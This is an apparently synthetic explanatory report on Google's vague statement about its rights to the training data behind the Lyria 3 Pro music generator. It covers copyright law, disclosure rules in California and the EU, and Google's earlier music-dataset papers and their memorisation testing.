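# Google's statement on training-data rights at the launch of Lyria 3 Pro

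## The Lyria 3 Pro launch and the statement Google made

Lyria 3 Pro is a music generator from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. A user types a description, and the model returns a track of up to three minutes, with vocals and lyrics if the user wants them. Google launched it on 25 March 2026. Google addressed the training data in one sentence of the announcement, saying it had trained Lyria 3 on materials that it and YouTube have a right to use. That sentence (the "rights statement" below) does not name any recording, owner or contract.

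The origin of the music matters because a generator learns from existing recordings, and copyright protects most commercial ones. Record labels have sued two of Google's competitors, Suno and Udio, for copyright infringement. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*, a trade report from July 2026, describes where those cases stand and notes that a group of independent musicians sued Google itself in March. Unlike a start-up, Google owns YouTube, so it already holds many recordings and has contracts with some of the companies that own them.

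### What Google launched

Google launched Lyria 3 on 18 February 2026, before Lyria 3 Pro. In *A new way to express yourself*, Google product managers Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) introduced the model as a test feature of Gemini, Google's chatbot app. It made 30-second tracks, with lyrics it wrote, from text, a photo or a video. They presented it as a bit of fun, and one of their examples was a comical R&B song about a sock. Google also added the model to Dream Track, a YouTube tool that makes soundtracks for short videos.

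Lyria 3 Pro followed five weeks later. It makes longer tracks and lets users control a song's structure by asking for an intro, verse, chorus or bridge in the prompt. The main launch post, Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*, suggests using the longer tracks in vlogs, podcasts and tutorial videos. People who make such videos often pay a library for background music, so Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out Epidemic Sound* treated the launch as a challenge to one of those libraries.

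Google released the new model in several products at once. Paying subscribers got it in the Gemini app, where it is limited to users over 18 and to eight languages (Google, *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro*, 2026). Google Vids, an app for making videos, received both the model for short tracks and the one for longer tracks. In a notice to business customers, Google (2026) suggested them for a product pitch or an advertisement. Companies could also try Lyria 3 Pro on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, for uses such as game soundtracks.

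Software developers got access through Google AI Studio, a workspace for trying out models, and through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs call a model. According to Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*, they can choose between Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3 Clip, a faster 30-second version. Google Cloud's *Lyria 3* (2026) gives 25 March as the release date of both. The last product was ProducerAI, a songwriting tool in which the user works on a track through conversation. It had joined Google Labs, the company's home for experimental products, on 24 February. According to Roman's *ProducerAI* (2026), it was already running on a preview of Lyria 3 at that time.

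Google released a newer model, Lyria 3.5, in July and later added it to the Gemini app, according to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*.

### The rights statement

The statement appears near the end of the launch post, in a paragraph about responsibility. Google says it designed and trained Lyria 3 "using materials that YouTube and Google has [sic] a right to use". It bases that right on "our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law".

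Terms of service are the standard conditions that a user accepts in order to use a website. Anyone who uploads a video to YouTube accepts its terms without negotiation, and so grants YouTube and its affiliates permission to use the video, known as the "YouTube licence". A partner agreement is a contract that YouTube or Google negotiates with a record label, a music publisher, a distributor (a company that delivers artists' recordings to online services) or a collecting society (a body that licenses music and collects royalties for many songwriters at once).

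Applicable law differs from the others because it covers copying for which nobody gave permission. In the United States, the main rule of this kind is fair use, under which courts weigh four factors to decide whether unlicensed copying is allowed. The European Union has a text and data mining exception, which lets a company copy works to analyse them by computer unless the rights holder has reserved that right. Applicable law would also cover the use of music whose copyright has expired.

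Google wrote of a right to use the training data, not of a licence, which is permission from the owner. The difference matters because a company that relies on fair use can copy a recording without asking or paying anyone and still say in good faith that it has a right to use it. Whether it is correct is for a court to decide. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an item on Lyria 3 in the newsletter The Batch, went further than Google's statement by saying that Google had licensed the training data, meaning the recordings, lyrics and descriptions from which the model learned.

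Google also does not say which source covers which music. Nearly all of the training data may have come from labels that signed contracts for this purpose, from uploads, or from copying that Google considers fair use. Google could have written the same sentence in each case, but the cases differ greatly for a musician who wants to know whether anybody asked permission or paid to use a particular song. The sources can also overlap. The same recording may be on YouTube because a fan uploaded it and also be covered by a label contract, and Google may believe that fair use would let it copy the recording anyway.

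The word "use" is also ambiguous, because permission to stream a song to listeners does not automatically include permission to copy it for training. Google evidently means use for training, since that is what the sentence is about, but whether a given contract or set of terms covers training depends on its text.

The post announces Lyria 3 Pro, but the rights statement mentions only Lyria 3. Three sentences later, Google names both models when it promises a watermark, so it does distinguish between them. Even so, "Lyria 3" in the rights statement more likely means the whole family. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the model card (a short technical description that developers publish with a model), covers Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions". In April, *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) used the same wording about rights for "Lyria 3 models".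 But Google did not say at the launch whether Lyria 3 Pro was trained on additional music.

Reporters noticed how little Google disclosed in the sentence. The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* quotes it and adds that Google will not share more details. Music Business Worldwide observed that the company was choosing its language carefully.

### Why training raises a copyright question

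People don't need a licence to listen to a song, but copyright gives the owner control over copying, and a developer cannot train a music model without making copies.

Google has not published in detail how it trained Lyria 3, but it has for a related model, Magenta RealTime, which plays a continuous stream of music that the user can steer. *Live Music Models* (Google DeepMind's Lyria Team, 2025) describes the process. The researchers took random 12-second clips from stock music, the ready-made kind that libraries supply for videos and advertisements. A codec, a program that compresses sound, then turned each clip into tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in a fixed table of 1,024. One second of stereo sound at the quality they used consists of 96,000 measurements, which the codec reduced to 400 tokens.

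The model was trained to predict how a clip of music continues. It received a coarse version of the clip's first ten seconds, 1,000 tokens long, and a short code for the musical style, and had to predict the 800 tokens that made up the last two seconds. After each batch of 512 clips, the training program slightly adjusted the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right answer more probable. It did this 1.86 million times, using about 950 million clips, counting repeats. Training leaves a set of weights that can continue a piece of music that was not in the training data.

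According to its model card, Lyria 3 instead uses latent diffusion, so it does not work on tokens in the strict sense. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains that a token comes from a finite vocabulary, whereas a latent is a list of real numbers that can take any value. In both designs, the generator works on a compressed version of the sound, and a decoder turns the result back into audio. In diffusion, the training program adds random noise to the compressed recording, and the model learns to identify that noise so it can be removed. To make a new track, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description.

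That guidance requires the model to connect words with sounds, so Google DeepMind attached text captions to the audio. It also removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. The developer needs access to the audio files to do all of this work.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the copying. Developers make copies when they download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to a different format and assemble a filtered selection. They copy the finished dataset again to fast storage for training, and the computer makes further temporary copies as it feeds the works to the model in batches. The weights may also contain a copy of a work if the model has retained it closely enough to reproduce it. This is called memorisation, and researchers disagree about how much of it occurs.

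The Office concluded that assembling a dataset from protected works "clearly" involves the owner's right of reproduction, and that deleting the files afterwards does not change this. Its report is an agency's analysis and does not bind courts, but most of the companies, scholars and rights holders who sent comments either agreed on this point or did not dispute it. The main dispute is over what excuses the copying, which the Office says could be a licence or some other defence. Google's three sources of rights are answers to that question.

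If some of the training data came from YouTube, as the mention of YouTube's rights suggests, Google may already have had many of the recordings on its own servers and not needed to take them from other websites. Moving them into a training dataset would still have produced new copies. The U.S. Copyright Office also points out that "publicly available" does not mean "authorized", so the fact that anyone can hear a song on YouTube does not show that its use in training was authorized.

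### Two copyrights in one track

A recorded song contains two works, each with its own copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* defines the musical composition as the music and any accompanying words, whose authors are the composer and the lyricist. It defines the sound recording as a particular recorded performance, whose author is the performer, the producer or both.

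Suppose Maya writes a melody, Tom writes the words, and both transfer their rights to a publisher. Maya then records the song for a label, which owns the recording. The composition and the recording are separate works, even though Maya contributed to both. Anyone who copies the audio file copies both works, but a contract with the label covers only the recording. If another band records the song, the publisher has a claim on the new version and Maya's label does not.

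Google needs rights to both the recording and the composition of every such track in its training data, and those rights may come from different sources. It might have a partner agreement with the label for the recording and rely on fair use for the composition. The rights statement refers only to "materials", so it also doesn't specify the source of each right. Even a complete list of Google's contracts with record labels would cover only the recordings.

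### The promises about outputs

Alongside the rights statement, Google made promises about the model's output. It said that Lyria 3 and Gemini "do not mimic artists" and that if a prompt names a musician, the system uses the name as broad inspiration. Filters check new tracks against existing content, and users must accept rules against infringing other people's intellectual property. Every track carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that software can detect.

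The watermark is the simplest of these. Anyone can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it, and Google says the mark is still detectable after the audio has been altered. This helps streaming services and listeners who want to know where a track came from. The watermark carries no information about the recordings the model learned from.

The promise about artists is not evidence either way on whether Google trained on a particular artist. To produce a track in the mood of a named singer, the system must link the name to a sound. That link could come from the singer's recordings in the training data, or equally from Gemini, which might turn the name into a description of genre, tempo and voice before the music model starts work.

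Google has not said in its launch posts what content the filters compare a track with, or how close a match has to be before they block it. In February Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded that the approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that violate their rights. Even a perfect filter would not settle whether a developer had permission to train on the music it used. If a developer copied millions of songs without permission but its model's tracks resembled none of them, the filter would block nothing. It would, however, block a chorus that came too close to a protected song, even if the developer had licensed every recording used in training.

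Filters may even make the training data harder to investigate. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that when a model reproduces a recording the user did not supply, the work must be present in the weights in some form. Such a near-copy would be among the best clues an outsider could have to what Google trained on, but a working filter would block it.

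## What Google has disclosed about the training data and what it has withheld

Outsiders can infer little from Lyria 3's output about the music it was trained on, so they depend on what Google tells them. Google has described the training data in blog posts, in answers to reporters and in the model card. It added some detail between February and April 2026, but left the subject out of its posts about Lyria 3.5, which it released in July.

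### How the wording changed

In the February post introducing Lyria 3, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" while training it. This commits Google to very little, since a company can be mindful of copyright and still rely on fair use.

The reference to partner agreements is also ambiguous. A contract with a label can permit a use or forbid it, so being mindful of partner agreements may only mean not breaching them. If YouTube had promised a label to keep its recordings out of AI training, for example, being mindful of that agreement would have meant leaving them out. In the rights statement, by contrast, partner agreements are one source of Google's right to use the material.

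Google first gave the fuller wording that same month, in response to a Billboard journalist's questions about the training, about five weeks before publishing it. MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself* reports that a Google representative initially repeated that the company was mindful of copyright and partner agreements. When the journalist pressed, the representative said that Google had trained Lyria only on music that it and YouTube have "a right to use", and named the same three sources of that right.

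In February, Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* used almost the same words to describe what it understood "mindful" to mean. It gave no source for them, but the match suggests that Google gave the explanation to more than one outlet. The article also recalled a January 2024 Billboard report that Google had trained earlier music models on copyrighted recordings before it approached the owners about licences.

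MusicRadar's account of the answer is a little stronger than the version Google later published. MusicRadar's paraphrase uses the words "only" and "music", whereas Google wrote "materials" and did not write "only". Most readers will take the published sentence to cover all of the training data, and Google probably means it that way, but Google did not explicitly promise in its launch posts that it used nothing else.

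Google put the sentence in its launch post on 25 March and dropped the word "mindful". On 7 April, Gupta and Miyara repeated it in a post for business customers of Vertex AI, under the heading "Commercial safety and responsible creation". They kept the grammatical slip ("YouTube and Google has"), so they probably pasted an approved text. The heading turns the sentence into a reassurance for companies worried about legal trouble over the music they generate, but Gupta and Miyara gave no further facts about the data. They also left out the March promise that Lyria 3 does not mimic artists.

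### The Lyria 3 model card

A developer would normally look for a description of the training data in the model card. Google DeepMind published the Lyria 3 card on the model's launch day in February and updated it in March. The card contains only one detail about the origin of the data, that Google trained the model "on audio data". It does not include the rights statement.

According to the card, Google filtered the data partly to improve "compliance". Google does not explain whether this means compliance with copyright law, its contracts or its own safety rules. If it means copyright law, Google removed some recordings because it had no right to use them, and it would be useful to know how it decided which ones.

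Google gives more detail about its equipment than about the music used for training. It names the chips (its own Tensor Processing Units) and the software (JAX and ML Pathways). It also lists two later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from selected examples of good output, and in reinforcement learning, feedback on its attempts steers it towards better ones. Both stages need their own data, which Google does not describe either.

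### Lyria 3.5 and the report of licensed data

Google released Lyria 3.5 on 29 July in Flow Music, formerly ProducerAI. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that the announcement did not explain how Google had trained the model and contained none of the copyright language from the February launch. A reporter at The Decoder asked Google about the training data and got no immediate response, according to *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections*.

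On 4 September Google added Lyria 3.5 to the Gemini app. Its announcement, *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026), deals with vocals, templates and track length. The FAQ on Google's product page, *Lyria 3.5*, covers the age limit, the watermark and how to write a good prompt. Neither page has anything on training data.

The Lyria 3 model card formally applies to Lyria 3.5, since it covers later versions. But the March update came four months before Lyria 3.5 and gives no indication of whether Google would add music for later models. Google may have trained Lyria 3.5 on the same recordings as Lyria 3, or on a much larger collection under new contracts.

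On 6 September, the French news site Le Fil IA reported in *Google intègre la génération de musique par IA dans Gemini* (2026) that Google had explicitly said it trained Lyria 3.5 exclusively on licensed content. If accurate, this would be an important change from the rights statement, because Google would no longer be relying on fair use.

The report's claim does not appear in Google's September announcement or on the product page, and Music Business Worldwide found nothing like it in the July announcement. The report is also a weak source, because AI agents wrote it by summarizing and translating an article in The Decoder and, according to the site, no human read it before publication. Google may have told The Decoder something that it did not publish itself, or "a right to use" may have become "licensed" in the retelling, as it did when The Batch wrote about Lyria 3.

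Even if Google did call the training data "licensed", the word might mean less than a musician would expect. In court, Google relies on the YouTube licence. If that licence counts, a model trained entirely on ordinary YouTube uploads would be trained on licensed content, even if no one was paid for the training.

### Google's answers about YouTube uploads

For most musicians, the main question is whether Google trained Lyria on the songs they uploaded to YouTube. The technology site The Verge asked Google this in June 2026, after the company had moved to dismiss the independent musicians' lawsuit. Google declined to comment, O'Brien reported in *Google won’t just admit it’s feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*.

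Google has been more open about its other models. O'Brien traces the admissions to April 2024, when YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that "some portion" of YouTube videos might be used to train models like Gemini. Later that year, YouTube confirmed in a blog post that it used uploads for AI. Axios' *What Google's AI knows about you* (2024) describes the post and adds that YouTube objected to other companies training on the same videos. Google then confirmed to CNBC that it had used uploads to train Gemini and Veo, its video generator. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* reports that creators cannot opt out.

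O'Brien thinks it "safe to assume" that Google did the same for Lyria. The rights statement supports this because it cites YouTube's terms of service, which matter mainly for material that users have uploaded.

It is harder to infer which uploads Google used. Mohan spoke only of a portion, and different contracts cover different music on YouTube. A famous singer's official video may fall under an agreement between YouTube and a label that could restrict training, while a song uploaded by an unsigned musician may fall only under the standard terms. Google could therefore have trained Lyria on millions of uploads and still have excluded most of the hits. If so, much of the training music would have come from the musicians with the least bargaining power.

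O'Brien attributes the refusal to the lawsuit, since Google has little to gain from going on record while the case is pending. That is a good explanation for the refusal in June, but Google was already vague in February, before these musicians had sued. The record labels had sued Suno and Udio by then, so Google may have been cautious for the same reason, or it may not have wanted competitors to learn its contract terms.

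### What is still missing

The table lists what Google has disclosed about the training data for Lyria 3 and later versions in its launch posts, model card and answers to reporters.

| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Audio that Google says it has a right to use under its terms, partner agreements and the law | Which recordings it used, how many came from YouTube uploads, and which right applies to which recording |
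| Number of works | Nothing | The number of recordings, compositions or hours of music |
| Named licensors | That Google relies on "partner agreements" | Any label, publisher or distributor that agreed to training |
| Payment | Nothing | Whether Google paid anyone for training, and how much |
| Consent | That Google relies partly on terms that uploaders accept and contracts that partners sign | Whether Google asked anyone specifically about training a music generator |
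| Opt-out | Nothing | Whether an owner could have kept a song out, or can keep it out of the next model |
| Cut-off date | Nothing | When Google stopped collecting music for each version |

Google names some musicians in connection with Lyria, but as users of the technology. In the March post, it mentioned the producer Yung Spielburg, who used Lyria while scoring a short film, and the DJ François K, who used it to make a song. It also said that its work with musicians in the Music AI Sandbox, a set of experimental tools, had helped shape Lyria 3. Those musicians' advice may well have improved the model, but that is a separate matter from whether the people whose recordings trained it consented.

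YouTube has since given artists more control over AI music on its site. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026) announced on 4 December a tool that finds AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice, so that the artist can ask YouTube to remove them, and said that YouTube would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from the money it pays out from music subscriptions. These measures apply to tracks that other people put on YouTube. An artist can use the tool against an imitation without learning whether Google trained Lyria on the artist's own recordings.

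### California's disclosure law

A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish some of the missing information. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the definition includes systems that generate audio and names Google among the companies the law obviously covers, so the law appears to apply to Lyria 3.

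The developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets, covering twelve categories of information. Plainstamp's *California AB 2013* lists several relevant to Lyria: the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and the use of copyrighted material. The summary must also give the period in which the developer collected the data, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A proper summary for Lyria would fill at least part of the table's rows on sources, number of works and cut-off date, but it would not have to list the songs.

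The legal commentary site Mondaq reports that Google posted its documentation by 1 January, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Google released Lyria 3 seven weeks later, so that documentation is unlikely to describe it. But CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems* explains that the duty to post documentation applies when a developer first releases a system and again whenever it significantly updates one.

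Goodwin adds that an update counts if it materially changes what a system can do or how well it does it. Lyria 3 Pro makes much longer tracks than Lyria 3, and Google advertised better vocals and lyrics for Lyria 3.5. Google would therefore have needed documentation for Lyria 3 in February, and there is a good case that it needed updates in March and July. Google mentions no such documentation in the launch posts or the model card. The card itself would not be enough, because it describes the type of data and the filtering but not the data's owners, quantity, copyright status or dates.

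A document that meets the law's terms might still tell a musician very little. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the twelve categories, and expects other developers to base theirs on these early examples. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that the AI companies are not taking the law seriously, and judges from the style of Anthropic's document that a chatbot wrote all of it. The law sets no specific penalty for noncompliance, but it has no exemption for trade secrets, so Google could not leave out who owns its datasets merely because it considers that information confidential.

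### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The provider must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

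The duty might not apply to Lyria 3. The Act reserves the term "general-purpose" for models that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. Lyria 3 writes lyrics and makes music in many styles, but this is arguably one task, so Google could reasonably say that a music generator falls outside the definition.

Some researchers read the duty more broadly. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks published and missing summaries, lists Veo 3.1 as a model that needs one but lacks it. If a video generator counts as general-purpose, a music generator might too, though the case is weaker for Lyria because video can show almost anything. The list is the researchers' preliminary view and does not bind Google or the AI Office.

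Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives an idea of what a summary for Lyria might contain. It covers Google's main chatbot models, the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google does not list Lyria as a member. The first version is dated 2 July 2026, a month before enforcement began and more than seven months after the first model in the family went on sale in the EU. In the meantime, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised Google for describing the training data only very briefly in its model card.

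The form requires little information about music. A provider reports the amount of audio as one of three ranges: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to one million hours, or more than one million hours. It must state whether it has commercial licences from rights holders and for which types of content, but the form has no field for the licensors' names. A songwriter who read such a summary for Lyria could learn that Google had licensed some audio, but not whether their own publisher had signed a licence.

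Google's answers are general even where the form leaves room for detail. It describes the Gemini audio as recorded sound, "including speech recordings and sound effects". It does not mention YouTube in the summary, although it had earlier confirmed that it trained Gemini on YouTube uploads. It gives users' chats with Gemini as its example of user data. Under other sources, it lists datasets that it "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", a description that could cover almost anything a company owns.

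AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found similar problems at other companies and criticised Google for using one document for a broad family of models. If Google ever covered Lyria in the same way, readers might not be able to distinguish the music data in a description that also covered text, images and speech.

The Gemini summary lists honouring robots.txt among the steps Google took to prepare the Gemini data. Website owners use this file to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. The Lyria 3 model card has an almost identical sentence without that step. This might mean that Google did not collect Lyria's music from other people's websites, where the file would have applied, but the evidence is weak because Google may equally have shortened the sentence.

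### Google Cloud's indemnity

For companies that use Lyria 3 in their own products, a more practical concern is who pays if a musician sues them. In October 2023, Google Cloud promised customers of its generative AI services an indemnity, which is a commitment to cover their legal costs and damages. It said the indemnity extended to claims that Google's use of training data had infringed somebody's rights. Such a promise moves the financial risk to Google without requiring it to disclose what the data contains.

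It is doubtful whether customers can rely on that promise for Lyria 3. In documentation last updated on 10 July 2026, Google Cloud lists both Lyria 3 Pro and the 30-second model as previews, subject to special terms for products not yet generally available. Customers may use the models commercially and pass the music on to others, but Google does not promise in the documentation to defend them if they do. A company that wants to put a Lyria track in an advertisement would therefore have to check its contract with Google first. Gupta and Miyara also offered no indemnity under "Commercial safety", only the rights statement, the output filters and the watermark.

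## What Google's published research shows about its music datasets

In papers from 2022 and 2023, Google's researchers gave the size of their music datasets and explained some of the cleaning and labelling, which is more than the company has disclosed about Lyria 3. The papers show how much music Google had collected for research before it announced the first Lyria in November 2023. They describe older models, so they can't be used to establish what Lyria 3 was trained on.

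### MuLan and the music videos

MuLan links music to words. Google used it to build models that generate music, which MuLan does not do itself. *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of neural networks. One turns ten seconds of audio into a list of 128 numbers, and the other does the same with a piece of text. Training adjusts both networks so that a recording and a text that belong together get similar lists. A computer can then find music for a phrase such as "Latin workout" by comparing the lists.

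This takes a huge number of examples. The researchers started with about 50 million "internet music videos" and took a 30-second audio clip from each, beginning 30 seconds in. They then used a music detector to discard every clip that was less than half music, which left about 44 million clips, or nearly 370,000 hours.

The text came from the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and from the names of 171 million playlists. Most of it had little to do with the sound. The researchers trained a language model on 700 hand-labelled sentences to recognise descriptions of music, then used it to filter the video descriptions and comments, which removed more than 99% of that text. They used simpler rules to clean up the titles and tags, which could include the names of the artist and the song. MuLan did about as well when they trained it on the unfiltered text.

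All of these filters concern quality. The researchers mention no licence and no step to check who owned the music or whether the owner had agreed to its use.

The researchers do not name the website either. YouTube is the obvious candidate, since Google owns it and it has all of these kinds of text. At least some of MuLan's training audio came from YouTube. The researchers added about two million ten-second clips from AudioSet, a labelled collection of sounds that Google took from YouTube videos, as the independent musicians suing Google note in their *Complaint* (2026). AudioSet was a smaller part of the training data, supplying one in six of the examples in each training batch.

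### MusicLM and Noise2Music

MusicLM, from January 2023, generates music from a written description. Few recordings come with a good description, so Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, trained the generator without captions. They used MuLan, which gives similar numbers to music and text that match. During training, they gave the generator MuLan's numbers for each recording. When a user typed a prompt, they gave it MuLan's numbers for the prompt instead. The generator could therefore learn from any collection of recordings.

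MusicLM generates music in stages. It first predicts 25 "semantic" tokens per second of music, which capture the broad structure, and then 600 "acoustic" tokens per second, which supply the detail of the sound.

The researchers trained two supporting models, which convert sound into tokens, on the Free Music Archive, a public dataset. They trained the generator on five million audio clips totalling 280,000 hours, but did not say where the clips came from, how they chose them or whether anyone had given permission.

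Google followed MusicLM with Noise2Music, which makes 30-second clips and is closer to Lyria 3 in method because it uses diffusion. For *Noise2Music*, Huang, Park and colleagues (2023) collected about 6.8 million music files and cut six 30-second clips from each. They labelled the clips with song titles, tags such as genre and artist name, and computer-written descriptions. They used LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, to describe 150,000 popular songs from their titles and artists, then used MuLan to pick which of the resulting four million sentences best fitted each clip. The 150,000 songs need not have been among the recordings, since LaMDA worked only from their titles and artists.

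The artist tags are relevant to Google's promise that Lyria 3 does not mimic artists, because Google trained an earlier generator on music labelled with the performer's name. That model could therefore have learned what particular artists sound like. Google has not said whether it labelled the Lyria 3 data the same way.

Huang, Park and colleagues also added about 300 hours of high-quality music from an internal Google library, using only tracks that do not require attribution. This is a rare mention of terms of use, and it applies to less than 0.1% of the audio. They do not give a source for the 6.8 million files.

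### The arithmetic behind "44 million clips and 280,000 hours"

The word "clip" means different things in these papers, as the average lengths show.

| Model | Recordings | Total hours | Average audio per recording | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | 44 million clips | Nearly 370,000 | 30 seconds | "Internet music videos" |
| MusicLM | 5 million clips | 280,000 | About 3.4 minutes | None |
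| Noise2Music | 6.8 million files | Nearly 340,000 | 3 minutes | None for the main dataset |

MuLan's 44 million clips of 30 seconds each come to about 367,000 hours, which matches the published total. For MusicLM, dividing 280,000 hours by five million clips gives about 3.4 minutes per clip, the length of an ordinary song, so most of the clips were probably whole tracks. The Noise2Music total also follows from its parts, but the paper mentions around 150,000 hours elsewhere and does not explain the difference.

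In the opening paragraph of the *Complaint*, the musicians accuse Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". The number of clips comes from MuLan and the number of hours from MusicLM. The plaintiffs distinguish the two datasets later, but the opening reads as if they were one, and the press repeated it that way. Musosoup's *Google tries to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* has "44 million clips, totalling roughly 280,000 hours". That would make the average clip 23 seconds long, but MuLan's clips were 30 seconds long.

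According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that Lyria 3 used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours "of the artists' music". Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* also presents the figures as Lyria 3's training data. But the papers give these figures for MuLan and MusicLM, and nobody has shown that the plaintiffs made any of that music.

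The combined figure is too low, since MuLan's dataset alone had more than 280,000 hours. But adding the two datasets' totals could count some songs twice.

### MusicLM's memorisation test

Agostinelli and colleagues also tested how much of its training music MusicLM could reproduce. They picked training examples at random and gave the model MuLan's tokens for each one, usually along with semantic tokens for up to the first ten seconds of the piece. The model then generated a five-second continuation, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers compared the 125 tokens it produced with those of the real recording.

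Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, even after a ten-second opening. Different tokens can sound alike, so the researchers also looked for approximate matches. They compared how often each token occurred in the two versions, ignoring their order and treating similar-sounding tokens as close. They set the threshold so that fewer than 0.01% of deliberately mismatched pairs would count as matches. By this measure, about 1% of the examples matched.

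Longer openings produced more matches, but the model produced some approximate matches even with no opening. The closest matches were in passages with very little variety, so some may be sounds that many recordings share rather than copied melodies.

These rates are low, but if the model memorised 0.2% of the dataset's five million clips, that would be 10,000. The random sample may also miss the songs most at risk, since a model is more likely to memorise music that appears many times in its training data.

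The test covered only the semantic stage. The acoustic stage adds variation, so the finished audio would differ more from the original. This reduces the risk of infringing the recording's copyright more than the composition's. When the researchers generated several versions from the same semantic tokens, the instruments and sound quality changed, but the versions tended to share a rhythm and part of the main melody. Audio generated from an exact semantic match could therefore reproduce some of the original tune.

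The developers of Stable Audio, a competing generator, later checked the finished sound instead. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) reports that they found 5,566 repeated recordings in their training data. They then compared their model's output with the whole training set, listened to the 50 closest pairs and found no memorisation. Their model uses latent diffusion, as Lyria 3 does, so this result is somewhat more relevant to Lyria 3 than the MusicLM result, but they trained it on different music.

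Outsiders cannot repeat MusicLM's test on Lyria 3 because they would need the recordings Google trained it on. A good result would not show that Google had permission to use those recordings, and neither would a working output filter.

### Why Google held the models back

Agostinelli and colleagues wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point", partly because of the risk of "misappropriation of creative content", biases in the training data and concerns about cultural appropriation. Huang, Park and colleagues also decided not to release Noise2Music until they understood its risks better. One concern was that it might caricature the singing of particular ethnic groups.

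The plaintiffs see the decision on MusicLM as evidence that Google knew its training was legally risky. The papers only partly support this. Huang, Park and colleagues use "misappropriation" to mean output that exactly matches a training example, so their concern is what the model might produce. Neither team wrote that it lacked permission to train on the music. Google opened MusicLM to the public in May 2023, about four months after the paper, through an app for trying experimental AI.

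### Magenta RealTime and the gap in ability

Google disclosed a little more about Magenta RealTime, the live music model it released in June 2025. Magenta, the Google research project behind the model, said in a blog post that it had used about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music for training. The programmer Willison noted in *Magenta RealTime* that the post gave no details of this music and hoped the coming paper would. The paper, *Live Music Models*, added only that the music came from "various providers".

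Google has not said on what terms it got the stock music. Magenta used the phrase "under permissive licenses" for the model's code and weights, which other people may download and use, but the plaintiffs at one point apply it to the music. Google probably had licences for the music, since stock libraries make their money by selling them, but it is unknown whether those licences covered AI training.

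The plaintiffs compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which was trained on stock music and makes mainly instrumental tracks. Lyria 3 can generate realistic vocals in many genres. They argue that the difference shows how much Google gained from copyrighted recordings.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a model that sings lyrics in eight languages almost certainly learned from many recordings of people singing, while Magenta RealTime had few of those. But the model's abilities cannot show whose recordings they were or whether Google had permission, because a model would learn the same things from a song whether or not the developer had licensed it. Stock music is normally under copyright too, so the plaintiffs' contrast between a "stock-music model" and a "copyrighted-music model" does not separate lawful from unlawful training.

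The gap also has other explanations. Google limited the singing in the training data on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RT* (2025) lists the mostly instrumental training data among Google's measures to reduce the model's effect on the music economy and culture. Magenta RealTime also cannot take lyrics as input, so it would be unlikely to sing real words even if it had been trained on more singing.

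Unlike Lyria 3, Magenta RealTime also has to generate music as fast as it plays, and its ten-second memory is too short to structure a song into a verse and a chorus. Google also trained Lyria 3 in two later stages but describes neither stage for Magenta RealTime.

Model size alone probably does not explain the difference. In June 2026, Magenta released a second version with 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about three times as many as the first. It trained this version on about 71,000 hours of stock music, again mostly instrumental. According to the model card, *Magenta RealTime 2*, it has similar limits in genre and singing. This fits the plaintiffs' view that the training data matters, but it is not evidence about the licences.

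A better test would be to train the same model once on licensed songs and once on a much larger unlicensed collection, with similar amounts of singing in each. Comparing the results would show how much the extra music helped, but only a company with both collections could run the test.

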